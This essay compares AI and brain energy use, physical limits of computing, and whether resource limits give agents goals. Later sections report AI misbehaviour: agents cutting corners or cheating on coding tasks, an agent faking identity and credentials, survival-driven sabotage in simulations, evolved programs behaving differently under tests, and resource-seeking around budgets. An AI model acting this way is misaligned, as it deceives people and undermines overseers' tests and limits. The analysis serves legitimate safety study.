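### Energy per answer

A short chatbot answer uses about as much energy as a brain uses in a minute. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) collects three estimates: 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, from OpenAI's chief executive; 0.24 for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini; and about 0.3 for a typical query to GPT-4o, from the research group Epoch AI. A brain running at 20 watts uses 0.3 watt-hours in 54 seconds. Most people would need longer than that to write the answer, and the rest of their body would be using energy too, so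 a machine may already use less energy than a person to write a short piece of text.

The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that video generation, extended reasoning and agents' tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. If a simple text query takes 0.3 watt-hours, a query needing a thousand times that would use the same energy as a human brain does in 15 hours.

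The developers of the leading closed models don't publish comparable energy figures, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). The Sustainable AI Group, a research company, has therefore estimated their models' energy use indirectly. Its *CLEER Dashboard* explains that the researchers measured open models on known hardware in more than 2,400 test runs, then matched each closed model to the open ones that performed most like it. They estimated that larger models such as Anthropic's Opus used nearly four times as much energy on average as the same companies' smaller ones. The matching is the weak point, because two models can respond at similar speeds on quite different hardware.

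The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The IEA projects that they will use 950 in 2030, raising their share of world electricity demand from 1.5% to about 3%. Much of the electricity data centres use still goes to things other than AI, but consumption by AI-focused centres grew by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres. At 20 watts each, 8.2 billion human brains use about 1,440 terawatt-hours a year, about three times what data centres used in 2025.

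### Twenty years of a brain and one training run

A brain that runs at 20 watts for 20 years uses 20 × 24 × 365 × 20 watt-hours, or about 3.5 megawatt-hours. A large language model does most of its learning in a single long training run, which people usually measure by the number of arithmetic operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations is a good comparison because Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than that.

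The energy for such a run depends on the chips:

*energy = (operations ÷ operations per second per chip) × power per chip*

Nvidia's GB300, a current AI chip, can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of that speed, or 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run takes 10¹¹ chip-seconds, which is 10,000 chips working for nearly four months. Wickham (2026) reports in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?* that a server with eight of these chips uses about 12.7 kilowatts, or 1.6 per chip. Cooling and power distribution add another 20%, bringing this to 1.9 kilowatts. Over 10¹¹ chip-seconds, that comes to 1.9 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 53 gigawatt-hours.

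A rougher calculation gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and that the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A one-gigawatt site with that capacity, running at 40% of peak speed, would finish the same run in about two days and use about 46 gigawatt-hours.

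| Use of energy | Amount | How long it would run a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 watt-hours | 43 seconds |
| A task 1,000 times as demanding as a 0.3 watt-hour query | 300 watt-hours | 15 hours |
| One hour of an eight-chip GB300 server | 12.7 kilowatt-hours | 26 days |
| 10²⁶ training operations | 53 gigawatt-hours | 300,000 years |
| All data centres in 2025 | 485 terawatt-hours | 2.8 billion years |

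The training run uses about 15,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in 20 years. This gap depends on both the number of operations and the energy each one takes. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match what a brain does, with serious estimates ranging from a hundred times less to a hundred times more. At 10¹⁵, a brain performs the equivalent of 6 × 10²³ operations in 20 years. The training run would then perform about 160 times as many operations, each taking about 95 times as much energy. A different estimate could change both factors a lot, but their product would stay the same.

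The comparison favors the brain because it leaves out the energy used during evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the structure of a newborn's brain, but the comparison doesn't count the food the newborn's ancestors ate. A language model starts from random numbers, but it also inherits the results of evolution through the human-written text it learns from. The comparison leaves out the energy used by the people who wrote that text, too.

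The figure for the final run also leaves out the experiments and abandoned attempts before it. Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that the figure includes the reinforcement learning done later in training, but a reply points out that the strongest models may have used more.

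However, a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes with almost no extra energy, whereas a brain serves one person, its skills die with it, and every child has to learn from scratch. If 100 million people used the model, each person's share of the 53 gigawatt-hours used to train it would be about 530 watt-hours, slightly more than a brain uses in a day.

### A profile that changes every year

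These figures will all soon be out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

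The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. One of their readers added that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may reflect a subsidy. Price is therefore an imperfect guide to physical resources. Other estimates are lower or vary more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold annual fall on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another.

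However, the IEA estimates that energy per AI task has also fallen at least tenfold a year, which subsidies cannot explain. Better chips account for only a small part of the fall in price, since Epoch AI finds that their performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year. Dividing the 13-fold yearly fall in price by 1.49 leaves a factor of almost nine for better models and software, fuller use of the chips and thinner profit margins.

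Kaplan likewise credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His data show that ability depends only loosely on the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and the gains came from later training.

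Kaplan's figures don't fit well with Epoch AI's finding that the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. He says that outside estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high, and Epoch AI has to rely on such estimates when companies publish nothing. Training compute may therefore have grown more slowly than Epoch AI found, at least at Anthropic.

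Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. Such a chip draws a few hundred watts, so a home computer can run a model close to last year's best on less power than a kettle uses. Total demand for energy and hardware still keeps rising because people use AI more and give it longer tasks.

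### How low could the energy go?

Physics sets a minimum for one kind of operation. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit of information must release heat. Suppose a memory cell might hold a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0 either way. Two possible pasts now lead to the same state of the cell. The laws of physics don't merge states like this at the smallest scale, so the lost difference has to pass into the random motion of the surroundings, which is heat. The least possible amount is

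*E = kT ln 2*

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The limit falls in proportion to the temperature, which is why it appears in speculation about computing in the cold far future.

Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's principle in 2012. They used a laser to hold a glass bead two micrometres wide in a trap with two hollows, and the bead's position represented one bit. They erased the bit by pushing the bead into one chosen hollow, regardless of where it had started. The more slowly they did this, the closer the average heat released came to Landauer's limit.

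Today's hardware uses far more energy than the physical limit requires. The training run above used 1.9 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, about 660 million times the limit for erasing one bit. This ratio overstates the gap, because multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes many small logical steps that each discard information. If an operation erases 1,000 bits, the hardware uses about 660,000 times the minimum. At that minimum, 10²⁶ operations would need only 80 kilowatt-hours, roughly the capacity of an electric car's battery.

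Ordinary chips will probably run into other limits first, because their wires have to charge and discharge and their transistors leak current. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that conventional silicon could become only about 200 times more efficient than the processors of that time. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain is about 95 times more efficient than the training run, so a 200-fold improvement would bring machines to about the brain's level.

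### Other ways to build a thinking machine

Engineers have tried several ways around these limits, and the measured results are promising but mostly small. One way is to move data less. Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, calculated in 2014 that fetching a 32-bit number from main memory took well over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. IBM's NorthPole chip has its memory right beside its processing units, an arrangement inspired by the brain. Modha and colleagues reported in 2023 that it recognised images with 25 times less energy than a graphics chip of the same manufacturing generation. But each chip holds only 224 megabytes. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters, the numbers it learns in training, would need more than 4,000 of them, so this design saves energy but requires more hardware.

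Other brain-inspired chips copy the way neurons fire, and use energy mainly when a signal arrives. Intel's Hala Point, a machine about the size of a microwave oven, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and uses less than a hundredth of that power. Hala Point's neurons are much simpler than real ones, although they can run up to 20 times faster.

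*Reversible computing* avoids Landauer's limit by not erasing anything. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can keep its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to clear its memory without discarding information. This takes extra memory and time, and the circuits save energy only if they switch gradually. The company Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered less than half of the energy in some simple circuits, and nobody has trained or run a large model this way.

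Conventional chips spend energy to suppress random electrical noise, while *thermodynamic computing* uses that noise to compute. Melanson and colleagues (2025) built a machine from eight connected electrical circuits that uses their natural fluctuations to draw random samples and invert small matrices (grids of numbers). The company Extropic estimated from simulations that its design could generate small pictures of clothing with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a graphics chip uses, though a language model would be a much harder test.

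Living neurons can also be part of a computer. In 2022 Kagan and colleagues placed about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game *Pong*. The electrodes signaled the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The researchers gave predictable stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss, and within five minutes the cultures were keeping the ball in play longer. The improvement was modest, and other neuroscientists objected to the researchers' description of the cells as "sentient".

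The company behind this work, Cortical Labs, now sells such systems and says that a rack of 30 draws between 850 and 1,000 watts. That is about 30 watts per system, more than a whole human brain uses, though each has only a tiny fraction of the brain's cells. Almost all of this power runs the electronics and the equipment that keeps the cells warm and fed. Cultured neurons have a metabolism, like the organisms in Jonas's argument, but people keep them alive.

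### Space, memory and heat

A trillion model parameters, at one byte each, fit on a storage drive smaller than a stick of chewing gum. To answer at a useful speed, however, a model needs its parameters in fast memory next to the processors, and the IEA expects a shortage of this memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Counting operations alone can therefore mislead about how much AI the world's hardware can run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an index that also includes memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

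Distance matters because signals take time to travel. Many nerve fibres in the cortex carry signals at only a few metres a second. At 5 metres a second, a signal takes 30 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels 6,000 kilometres, a little more than the distance from London to New York. A machine could therefore have halves on opposite sides of the Atlantic and still pass messages between them as quickly as a brain does. But it would lose much of its speed. A processor that takes two billion steps a second finishes each one before light can travel more than 15 centimetres, so components that have to work in step need to be close together.

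Packing chips closely makes them hard to cool. Doubling every dimension of a solid block of chips multiplies the heat it produces by eight but its surface area by only four, so engineers have to run air or liquid through the middle, as the body does with blood. Wickham's eight-chip server takes up roughly 135 litres and gives off more than 90 watts per litre, compared with about 15 for a brain. The IEA expects that by 2027 a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and would have to shed as much heat as 30 gas boilers produce.

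Powering a data centre can take far more land than housing its computers. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, and Meta has planned about 37 hectares of floor space for it. A solar farm yields roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so a one-gigawatt data centre running only on solar power would need about 100 square kilometres of solar farm, plus batteries.

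A human brain runs on 20 watts, but supplying that power as food takes much more land than supplying it as solar electricity. The world has about 6,000 square metres of farmland and pasture per person, and the brain's share of a person's food accounts for roughly 1,000 of them. Two square metres of solar farm would supply a machine with the same power.

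## Do limits on energy and computing change what a system wants?

A limit on energy or computing can change a machine's structure, its methods or its goals. Researchers have good evidence that limits change structure and methods, but much less that they change goals. A shortage can affect a system without changing what it wants. For example, a family with little money may live in a small flat, cook cheap meals and look for better-paid work, but only the job search is an attempt to get more money. Evolution gave people both hunger and brains that run on about 20 watts, but an AI kept short of electricity or chips would not necessarily start wanting more of them.

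### Networks that learn to save energy

Many neuroscientists think the brain relies on *predictive coding*, in which it predicts what the senses will register next and suppresses the signals it expected, so that surprises get most of the processing. Researchers built predictive coding into earlier computer models. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* (Ali, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network trained only to use less energy would develop it on its own.

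Ali and colleagues trained a network of 784 units, one for each pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit. They showed it ten digits in numerical order, starting at any digit and returning to 0 after 9. Training could alter the connections between units but not the strength of the incoming picture. They measured energy use by the size of each unit's total input, which stands in for the energy neurons use to fire and pass signals to each other. The network could therefore save energy by cancelling the picture as it arrived, but only if it could predict the next digit.

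The trained networks did this. About 17 units in each network specialised in prediction, mostly near the edges of the picture, where the pixels are usually black and the units were otherwise little used. Other units responded to unexpected input, such as a digit out of order. When the researchers disabled the prediction units, the network could no longer use the earlier digits to predict the next one, and cancelled only roughly an average of all ten digits. Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, found that a network trained to save energy also learned to predict what an eye would see after its next movement. Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, report that the same approach works with more realistic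 neurons that fire in spikes.

Limits on wiring also affect a network's structure. In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) placed a network's units in three-dimensional space and limited how they could communicate while the network learned a simple reasoning task. The networks developed features common in primate brains, such as clusters of closely connected units with a few links between clusters. But the task also shapes the structure. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* describes networks whose connections first followed the brain's geometry, then partly departed from it as the networks learned their task.

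In a University of Cambridge press release, Achterberg spoke of the brain's "goal of spending as few resources as possible", which is a loose use of "goal". In Ali and colleagues' experiment, saving energy was the only target, but it was the target of the training procedure. The finished network had no action that could bring it more power. The researchers also had to prevent the network from weakening the incoming picture, because it could then have learned to save energy by ignoring its input.

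### The best program for a given machine

Limits on computing also affect how a system should go about its work. A perfectly rational agent would choose the best possible action at every moment, but working out the best action takes time. A chess program that insisted on finding the ideal move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that real machines can meet, called *bounded optimality*. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better:

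*best program = the program l, among those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)*

Here *V* is the average value of what happens when the program runs on that machine in environment *E*.

In one of their examples, an agent can use any of three procedures to choose an action. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the resulting actions are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent must act within 6 seconds, the 5-second procedure is best. If it has 10 seconds, it should use the 7-second one. But if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in those 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The 5-second procedure has a 50% chance and is worth 0.25, so the agent should use that one and accept a less thorough answer.

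Sometimes an agent has no deadline, but each second of delay makes the result less valuable, as when a taxi is waiting. The agent should then pick the procedure with the highest *q − ct*, where *q* is the quality of the result, *t* is the time it takes in seconds and *c* is the value lost per second. An answer with a quality of 0.8 after one second is better than one with a quality of 0.95 after four seconds if *c* is 0.1, but worse if *c* is 0.02.

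In these examples, the best program changes while the agent's purpose stays the same. Russell and Subramanian treat the measure of success as external to the agent. The designer sets it, and the program need not represent it. Their theory takes the goal as fixed and describes how an agent should respond to a limit, so it can't be used to determine whether a limit might change the goal.

Psychologists have applied the idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, look for the way of thinking that gives the best result after subtracting the cost of the thinking:

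*net value = expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort used*

Comparing options takes time and effort that a person could have used for something else. Suppose someone who wants to win at least $5 must choose among seven gambles, and the second one they examine pays between $5.50 and $9.75. Taking it without looking at the remaining five may be sensible, because studying them takes effort and the second is good enough.

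Lieder and Griffiths think that instead of doing this calculation, people use simple rules, supplied by evolution and learning, that give roughly the right answer. They say it is too early to know how close people come. A creature can therefore think economically without wanting to save anything. People can also ignore a limit that matters to them. Lieder and Griffiths mention consumers who don't become more frugal as their bank balance drops, even though they could check it for free, perhaps because their attention is limited.

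### Training models to think less

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so a model earns the same for a correct answer that takes 50 tokens as for one that takes 2,000. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a small model from Alibaba with a bonus for brevity:

*reward for a correct answer = 1 + 0.3 × (1 − tokens used ÷ maximum allowed)*

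They compared several versions on a set of 500 maths problems. In some, the length of wrong answers also affected the reward.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Length counts for correct answers only, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Length counts for correct answers only, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Length also counts very slightly for wrong answers | 65.8% | 901 |

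The first run shortened the model's reasoning by 59% with little loss of accuracy. The second run differed only in its random starting conditions, but the model learned to write so little that it could no longer solve many of the problems. Lee and colleagues got steadier results by easing the pressure to write less whenever accuracy fell. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a simple length penalty also made a smaller model less accurate. Its answers to school maths problems shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

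Other methods try to discourage only wasteful reasoning. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes one that penalises length more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) describes a method that needs no penalty. The model gets several problems to solve within one shared token limit and earns a reward for each correct answer. Longer reasoning on one problem reduces the total reward only when it uses up tokens that another answer needed.

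These are all changes in method. A model trained this way may habitually write less, even when tokens are plentiful. It also can't obtain a larger allowance during training, so it has no opportunity to learn to seek one.

### What one more unit is worth

An agent that can obtain more of a limited resource has to weigh the benefit against what it must give up to get it. The resource's *shadow price* is how much better the agent could do at its goal with one more unit. *LACONIC* (2026) uses a similar quantity in training to hold a model's average response length near a chosen budget. The training process tracks this value, and the model does not need access to it.

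Now suppose an agent does know what its budget is worth. It has *B* units of compute, and the value of the work it can do with them is

*V(B) = 100B ÷ (B + 10)*

With 10 units it achieves 50, with 90 units it achieves 90, and it never quite reaches 100. The shadow price is the slope of this curve:

*V′(B) = [100(B + 10) − 100B] ÷ (B + 10)² = 1000 ÷ (B + 10)²*

The shadow price is 2.5 at 10 units and only about 0.6 at 30. If a unit costs 1 to obtain, measured on the same scale as *V*, the agent gains by obtaining more until the shadow price falls to 1. That happens when (B + 10)² = 1000, so the agent stops near *B* = 21.6. An agent that started with 30 units would not look for more.

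By contrast, an agent whose work is worth *V* = 5B never stops acquiring units, because each one adds 5 in value and takes 1 to obtain, for a net gain of 4.

A *satiable goal* is one that an agent can achieve fully, or nearly so, with a limited amount of resources. Whether such a goal limits how much the agent seeks depends on the goal's exact form and on how easily the agent can get resources. An agent with a modest goal might also keep gathering resources to be surer of achieving it. The table includes such an agent, whose chance of failure halves with each extra unit.

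| Value of having B units | Stops at, if a unit costs 1 | Stops at, if a unit costs 0.001 | Stops at, if units are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per unit up to 20 units, then nothing more | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 × the chance of success, 1 − (½)ᴮ | 6 | 16 | Never |
| 100B ÷ (B + 10) | 21.6 | 990 | Never |
| 5B | Never | Never | Never |

When resources become a thousand times cheaper, the agent that wants to be sure of success goes from 6 units to 16, which is little cause for concern. The agent with *V* = 100B ÷ (B + 10) goes from 21.6 to 990, though its work can never be worth more than 100. A goal that leads to modest resource use now could therefore lead to much greater use later, because computing keeps getting cheaper and a more capable agent may find easier ways to obtain it. Only the first agent has a firm limit, because its shadow price falls to zero at 20 units, just as extra energy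 was worthless to the agent in the earlier regional model that could use only 5 units.

One-off costs can also stop an agent from acquiring more resources. If an agent with *V* = 100B ÷ (B + 10) went from 10 units to 21.6, the value of its work would rise by 18.4 and the extra units would cost 11.6, for a net gain of 6.8. If it first had to spend 10 on access to the supply, it would do better to stay at 10 units. The agent with *V* = 5B would pay this entry cost if it could get at least three more units.

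Keeping an agent short of resources makes each unit more valuable to it. In the main example, the shadow price at 2 units is almost 7. A tight budget may prevent an agent from doing much harm, but it also gives the agent more reason to look for a way around the budget.

An agent adopts the goal of raising a limit only if it represents the limit, can change it, and gains enough by doing so. The goal is instrumental, so it should disappear when extra energy or computing no longer helps with the task. This reasoning applies to agents that choose by comparing consequences. Walter designed his tortoise to head for its charger without comparing anything, and training could leave an AI with a similar habit.

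### Models that can see their budget running out

Some language models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimate how close they are to a limit they cannot change. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Cognition, an AI company, saw Sonnet 4.5 summarise its work and make quicker decisions as its working memory filled up. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it estimated that it was running out of room, even when it had plenty left. *Lost in Context* calls this "context anxiety". It reports that models often have the skills for a long task but give up early because they misjudge how much effort it will take, and that they can learn other strategies.

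These models responded to their estimate of the limit, which was tighter than the real one. An agent's estimate of its budget can therefore affect its behavior more than the actual budget does.

*Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, a post in the newsletter Wondering About AI, gives a second-hand account of research on Claude's internal activity. The researchers found a pattern that they linked to desperation, and it appeared when Claude recognised that it was using up its tokens. When they artificially strengthened the pattern, Claude wrote broken code, took bad shortcuts and tried to cheat on programming tasks. This looks more like distress than calm budgeting does, but the limit still affected Claude's methods, and none of these actions would get it more tokens.

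### The Energy Society

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a simulation in which language-model agents can get more of the resource they think with. Five agents, each running on a different small model, spend energy whenever they write. A call to a model costs

*C = k × T × S^α*

where *T* is the number of tokens it writes, including its reasoning, and *S* is the model's size in billions of parameters. The researchers set *k* to 0.015 and *α* to 0.5, so 1,000 tokens cost 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for a model of size 9.

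Each day the agents recommend actions to one another. Each agent then tries a job, donates energy or does nothing. The jobs are exam questions, and a correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents that solve the same job split the reward. An agent with no energy shuts down until another agent donates some. The agents' aim was to maximise their own energy in the competitive version and the group's total in the cooperative version. Each version ran five times for up to 30 days.

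| Model | Days active, competitive | Energy earned per unit spent, competitive | Days active, cooperative | Share of actions spent donating, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 1.39 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 1.13 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 1.42 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 0.55 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 0.38 | 10.4 | 0% |

The agents knew their energy level and how much energy each token used, and they could earn more energy. The two larger models still used far more than they earned. In a further test, Hansen and colleagues removed the extra energy charge for larger models, and no agent shut down. The larger models still used the most energy because they wrote more.

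Dividing each model's spending by its price per token shows that the price had little effect on how much the competitive agents wrote. The largest model wrote about 10,000 tokens a day at 0.045 units per token and about 10,200 at 0.015. The other four also wrote nearly the same amount at either price. An agent can therefore fail to respond to a limit even when it has accurate information about the limit and a strong reason to respond. In the cooperative runs, however, the largest model wrote only about half as much at the higher price, perhaps because it was often running on a small donation.

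The competitive agents never donated energy, while the cooperative agents donated mainly to revive the two larger models, sometimes at serious risk to themselves. The Gemma agent shut down in two of the five cooperative runs and in none of the competitive ones. The donations probably didn't help the group, because a donation only moves energy from one agent to another, and the revived models went on to earn less than half of what they spent. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the donors were trying to preserve the group's capacity to earn. When the researchers removed the size charge, no agent donated because no agent needed reviving.

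Scarcity didn't lead to a scramble for energy. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs, all three smaller models stayed active throughout the competitive runs, and the agents spent slightly less energy on average, mostly because they wrote less when choosing what to do. Past experience affected their choices more than scarcity did. When the researchers removed the agents' memory of earlier days, hard jobs rose from 38% to 57% of the competitive agents' attempts, presumably because they no longer had a record of their failures.

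Hansen and colleagues also let agents spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only one agent did so, four times, and only in the competitive version. Sabotage used up the agent's turn, so it could not earn anything that day. The competitive agents were more inclined to steer several others towards the same job, which would have split the reward.

As in DECIDE-SIM, the agents had instructions to survive, so the experiment can't show that a limit on energy gave them that aim. The instruction had a limited effect, since changing one sentence about their aim led some of them to risk their survival. The differences between large and small models are less certain because, with only five models from three families, they may reflect family as much as size.

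### An agent that has to earn its tokens

Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes a small experiment that explicitly tied computing to money. The instructions told two agents to make money "by any means necessary". Every $100 an agent earned would buy it a million more tokens, and it would "DIE" if it ran out of tokens. Each agent had a computer, email and a bitcoin wallet, but another language model simulated the outside world. One agent learned that it had 10,000 tokens left, and the other that it had a million.

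A token should have been worth much more to the poorer agent, since earning a single dollar at the advertised rate would have doubled its supply. But looking for work also used tokens. The agent tracked its budget, combined several actions into one step and dropped any plan it thought would need more tokens than it could spare. It repeatedly reminded itself to act lawfully, and near the end it wrote, "I'd rather die honest at 418 tokens than rich by breaking verification systems".

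The richer agent explored more widely and behaved worse. It invented a name, date of birth and address for a website that required real ones, and claimed work experience it didn't have. It also did a few small jobs for a possible $10 tip but hadn't earned anything when its run was stopped after 50 turns.

There was only one run of each kind, so the difference in honesty could easily be due to chance. A larger budget might also give an agent more opportunities to break rules, since the agent with the smaller budget never got far enough to fill in many forms. Both agents suspected early on that their world was simulated, and telling an agent in another run that its world was real only drew its attention to the question.

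Both agents had instructions to make money, so they would have had a reason to seek tokens even if they didn't care about running out. The agents in the Energy Society also had instructions to gather energy, with no upper limit. Neither experiment gave an agent a task it could finish with plenty of resources to spare and then let it choose whether to keep collecting.

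## Could AI acquire survival drives without having evolved?

In most of these simulations, people told the agents to survive or to gather energy. Animals don't need such instructions, because they descend from creatures that stayed alive long enough to breed. Tony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that AI has no survival instinct because it lacks this history. Russell replied to their article with his coffee robot.

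They argue that intelligence evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce, but that it supplies only the means to these goals. The goals come from instincts, which even the simplest animals have. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", and people can apply AI's intelligence to any goal they choose.

The claims about animals are fairly safe. The step from animals to machines holds only if natural selection is the only source of a survival drive, but an agent might also acquire one by working out that it has to keep running to finish a task, or by imitating the people whose writing it learned from. The conclusion also depends on people giving a machine the goals they intend. And the argument is based on how AI has developed so far, so it would no longer apply if selection began to act on AI.

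### What selection requires

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection doesn't depend on DNA or living cells, so computer programs can evolve too.

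A small advantage can have a large effect if it lasts. Suppose that some copies of a program have a trait that gets them copied *r* times as often as the others. Suppose also that in each generation, somebody finds and deletes a fraction *d* of the copies with the trait. After *n* generations,

*ratio of copies with the trait to copies without it = starting ratio × [r(1 − d)]ⁿ*

If 1 copy in 100 has the trait at the start, *r* is 1.1 and nobody deletes anything, more than half the copies will have it after 49 generations, even if no program wants to spread. If people delete one in five copies with the trait each generation, the ratio of copies with the trait to copies without it shrinks by 12% a generation and the trait dies out. The ratio stays constant at *d* = 1/11, so people have to delete about 9% of the copies with the trait in every generation to stop it from spreading.

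### Tierra and Avida

Researchers have watched programs evolve since 1990, when the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that did nothing except copy itself. Ray released it into *Tierra*, a block of memory in a simulated computer, where the copies took turns using the processor. Copying sometimes introduced errors. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, mostly the oldest and the most error-prone.

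A 45-instruction program soon appeared that had lost its copying code. It ran a neighbour's instead, and it reproduced faster because it was shorter. These parasites multiplied until they ran short of hosts. Some hosts evolved resistance. Others became what Ray called hyperparasites, which used a parasite's processor time to copy themselves when it tried to run their code. Programs that did their own copying also became more efficient. One with 22 instructions could copy itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for Ray's original.

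Ray's longer runs lasted hundreds of millions of steps. If about 400 programs shared the processor, one generation of the original program took roughly 336,000 steps, so 500 million steps would span about 1,500 generations.

This kind of digital evolution produces traits that nobody chose. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* lists parasitism, deception and arms races among the results. Tierra's programs competed for memory and processor time much as animals compete for territory and food. But a 45-instruction parasite can't represent its own future, so it is more like a bacterium swimming towards sugar than a person who fears death.

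*Avida*, a later system of the same kind, gives programs extra processor time for doing calculations. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues started 50 populations, each with room for 3,600 programs, from an ancestor that could copy itself but couldn't calculate anything. They rewarded nine logical operations, with the largest reward for the hardest, which compares two numbers bit by bit. This operation evolved in 23 of the populations within roughly 10,000 to 20,000 generations. It didn't evolve in any of another 50 populations where it was the only operation rewarded.

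Lenski and colleagues chose what to reward, so their experiment was closer to breeding than Tierra was. Breeding can go wrong, however, as Avida's co-creator Charles Ofria found when he tried to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Ofria tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off for a while and then rose again. The test environment had different inputs from the main one. The programs were very simple and had no understanding of what a test was, but they had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs. Joel Lehman and colleagues tell this story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020).

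### Does the market breed selfish AI?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between armies already meets the conditions for natural selection, because AI systems differ from each other, some attract more users than others, and traits pass from one system to the next. According to *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024), traits can pass on when people copy a model, retrain it or reuse its design and data, or when AI systems learn behavior from each other.

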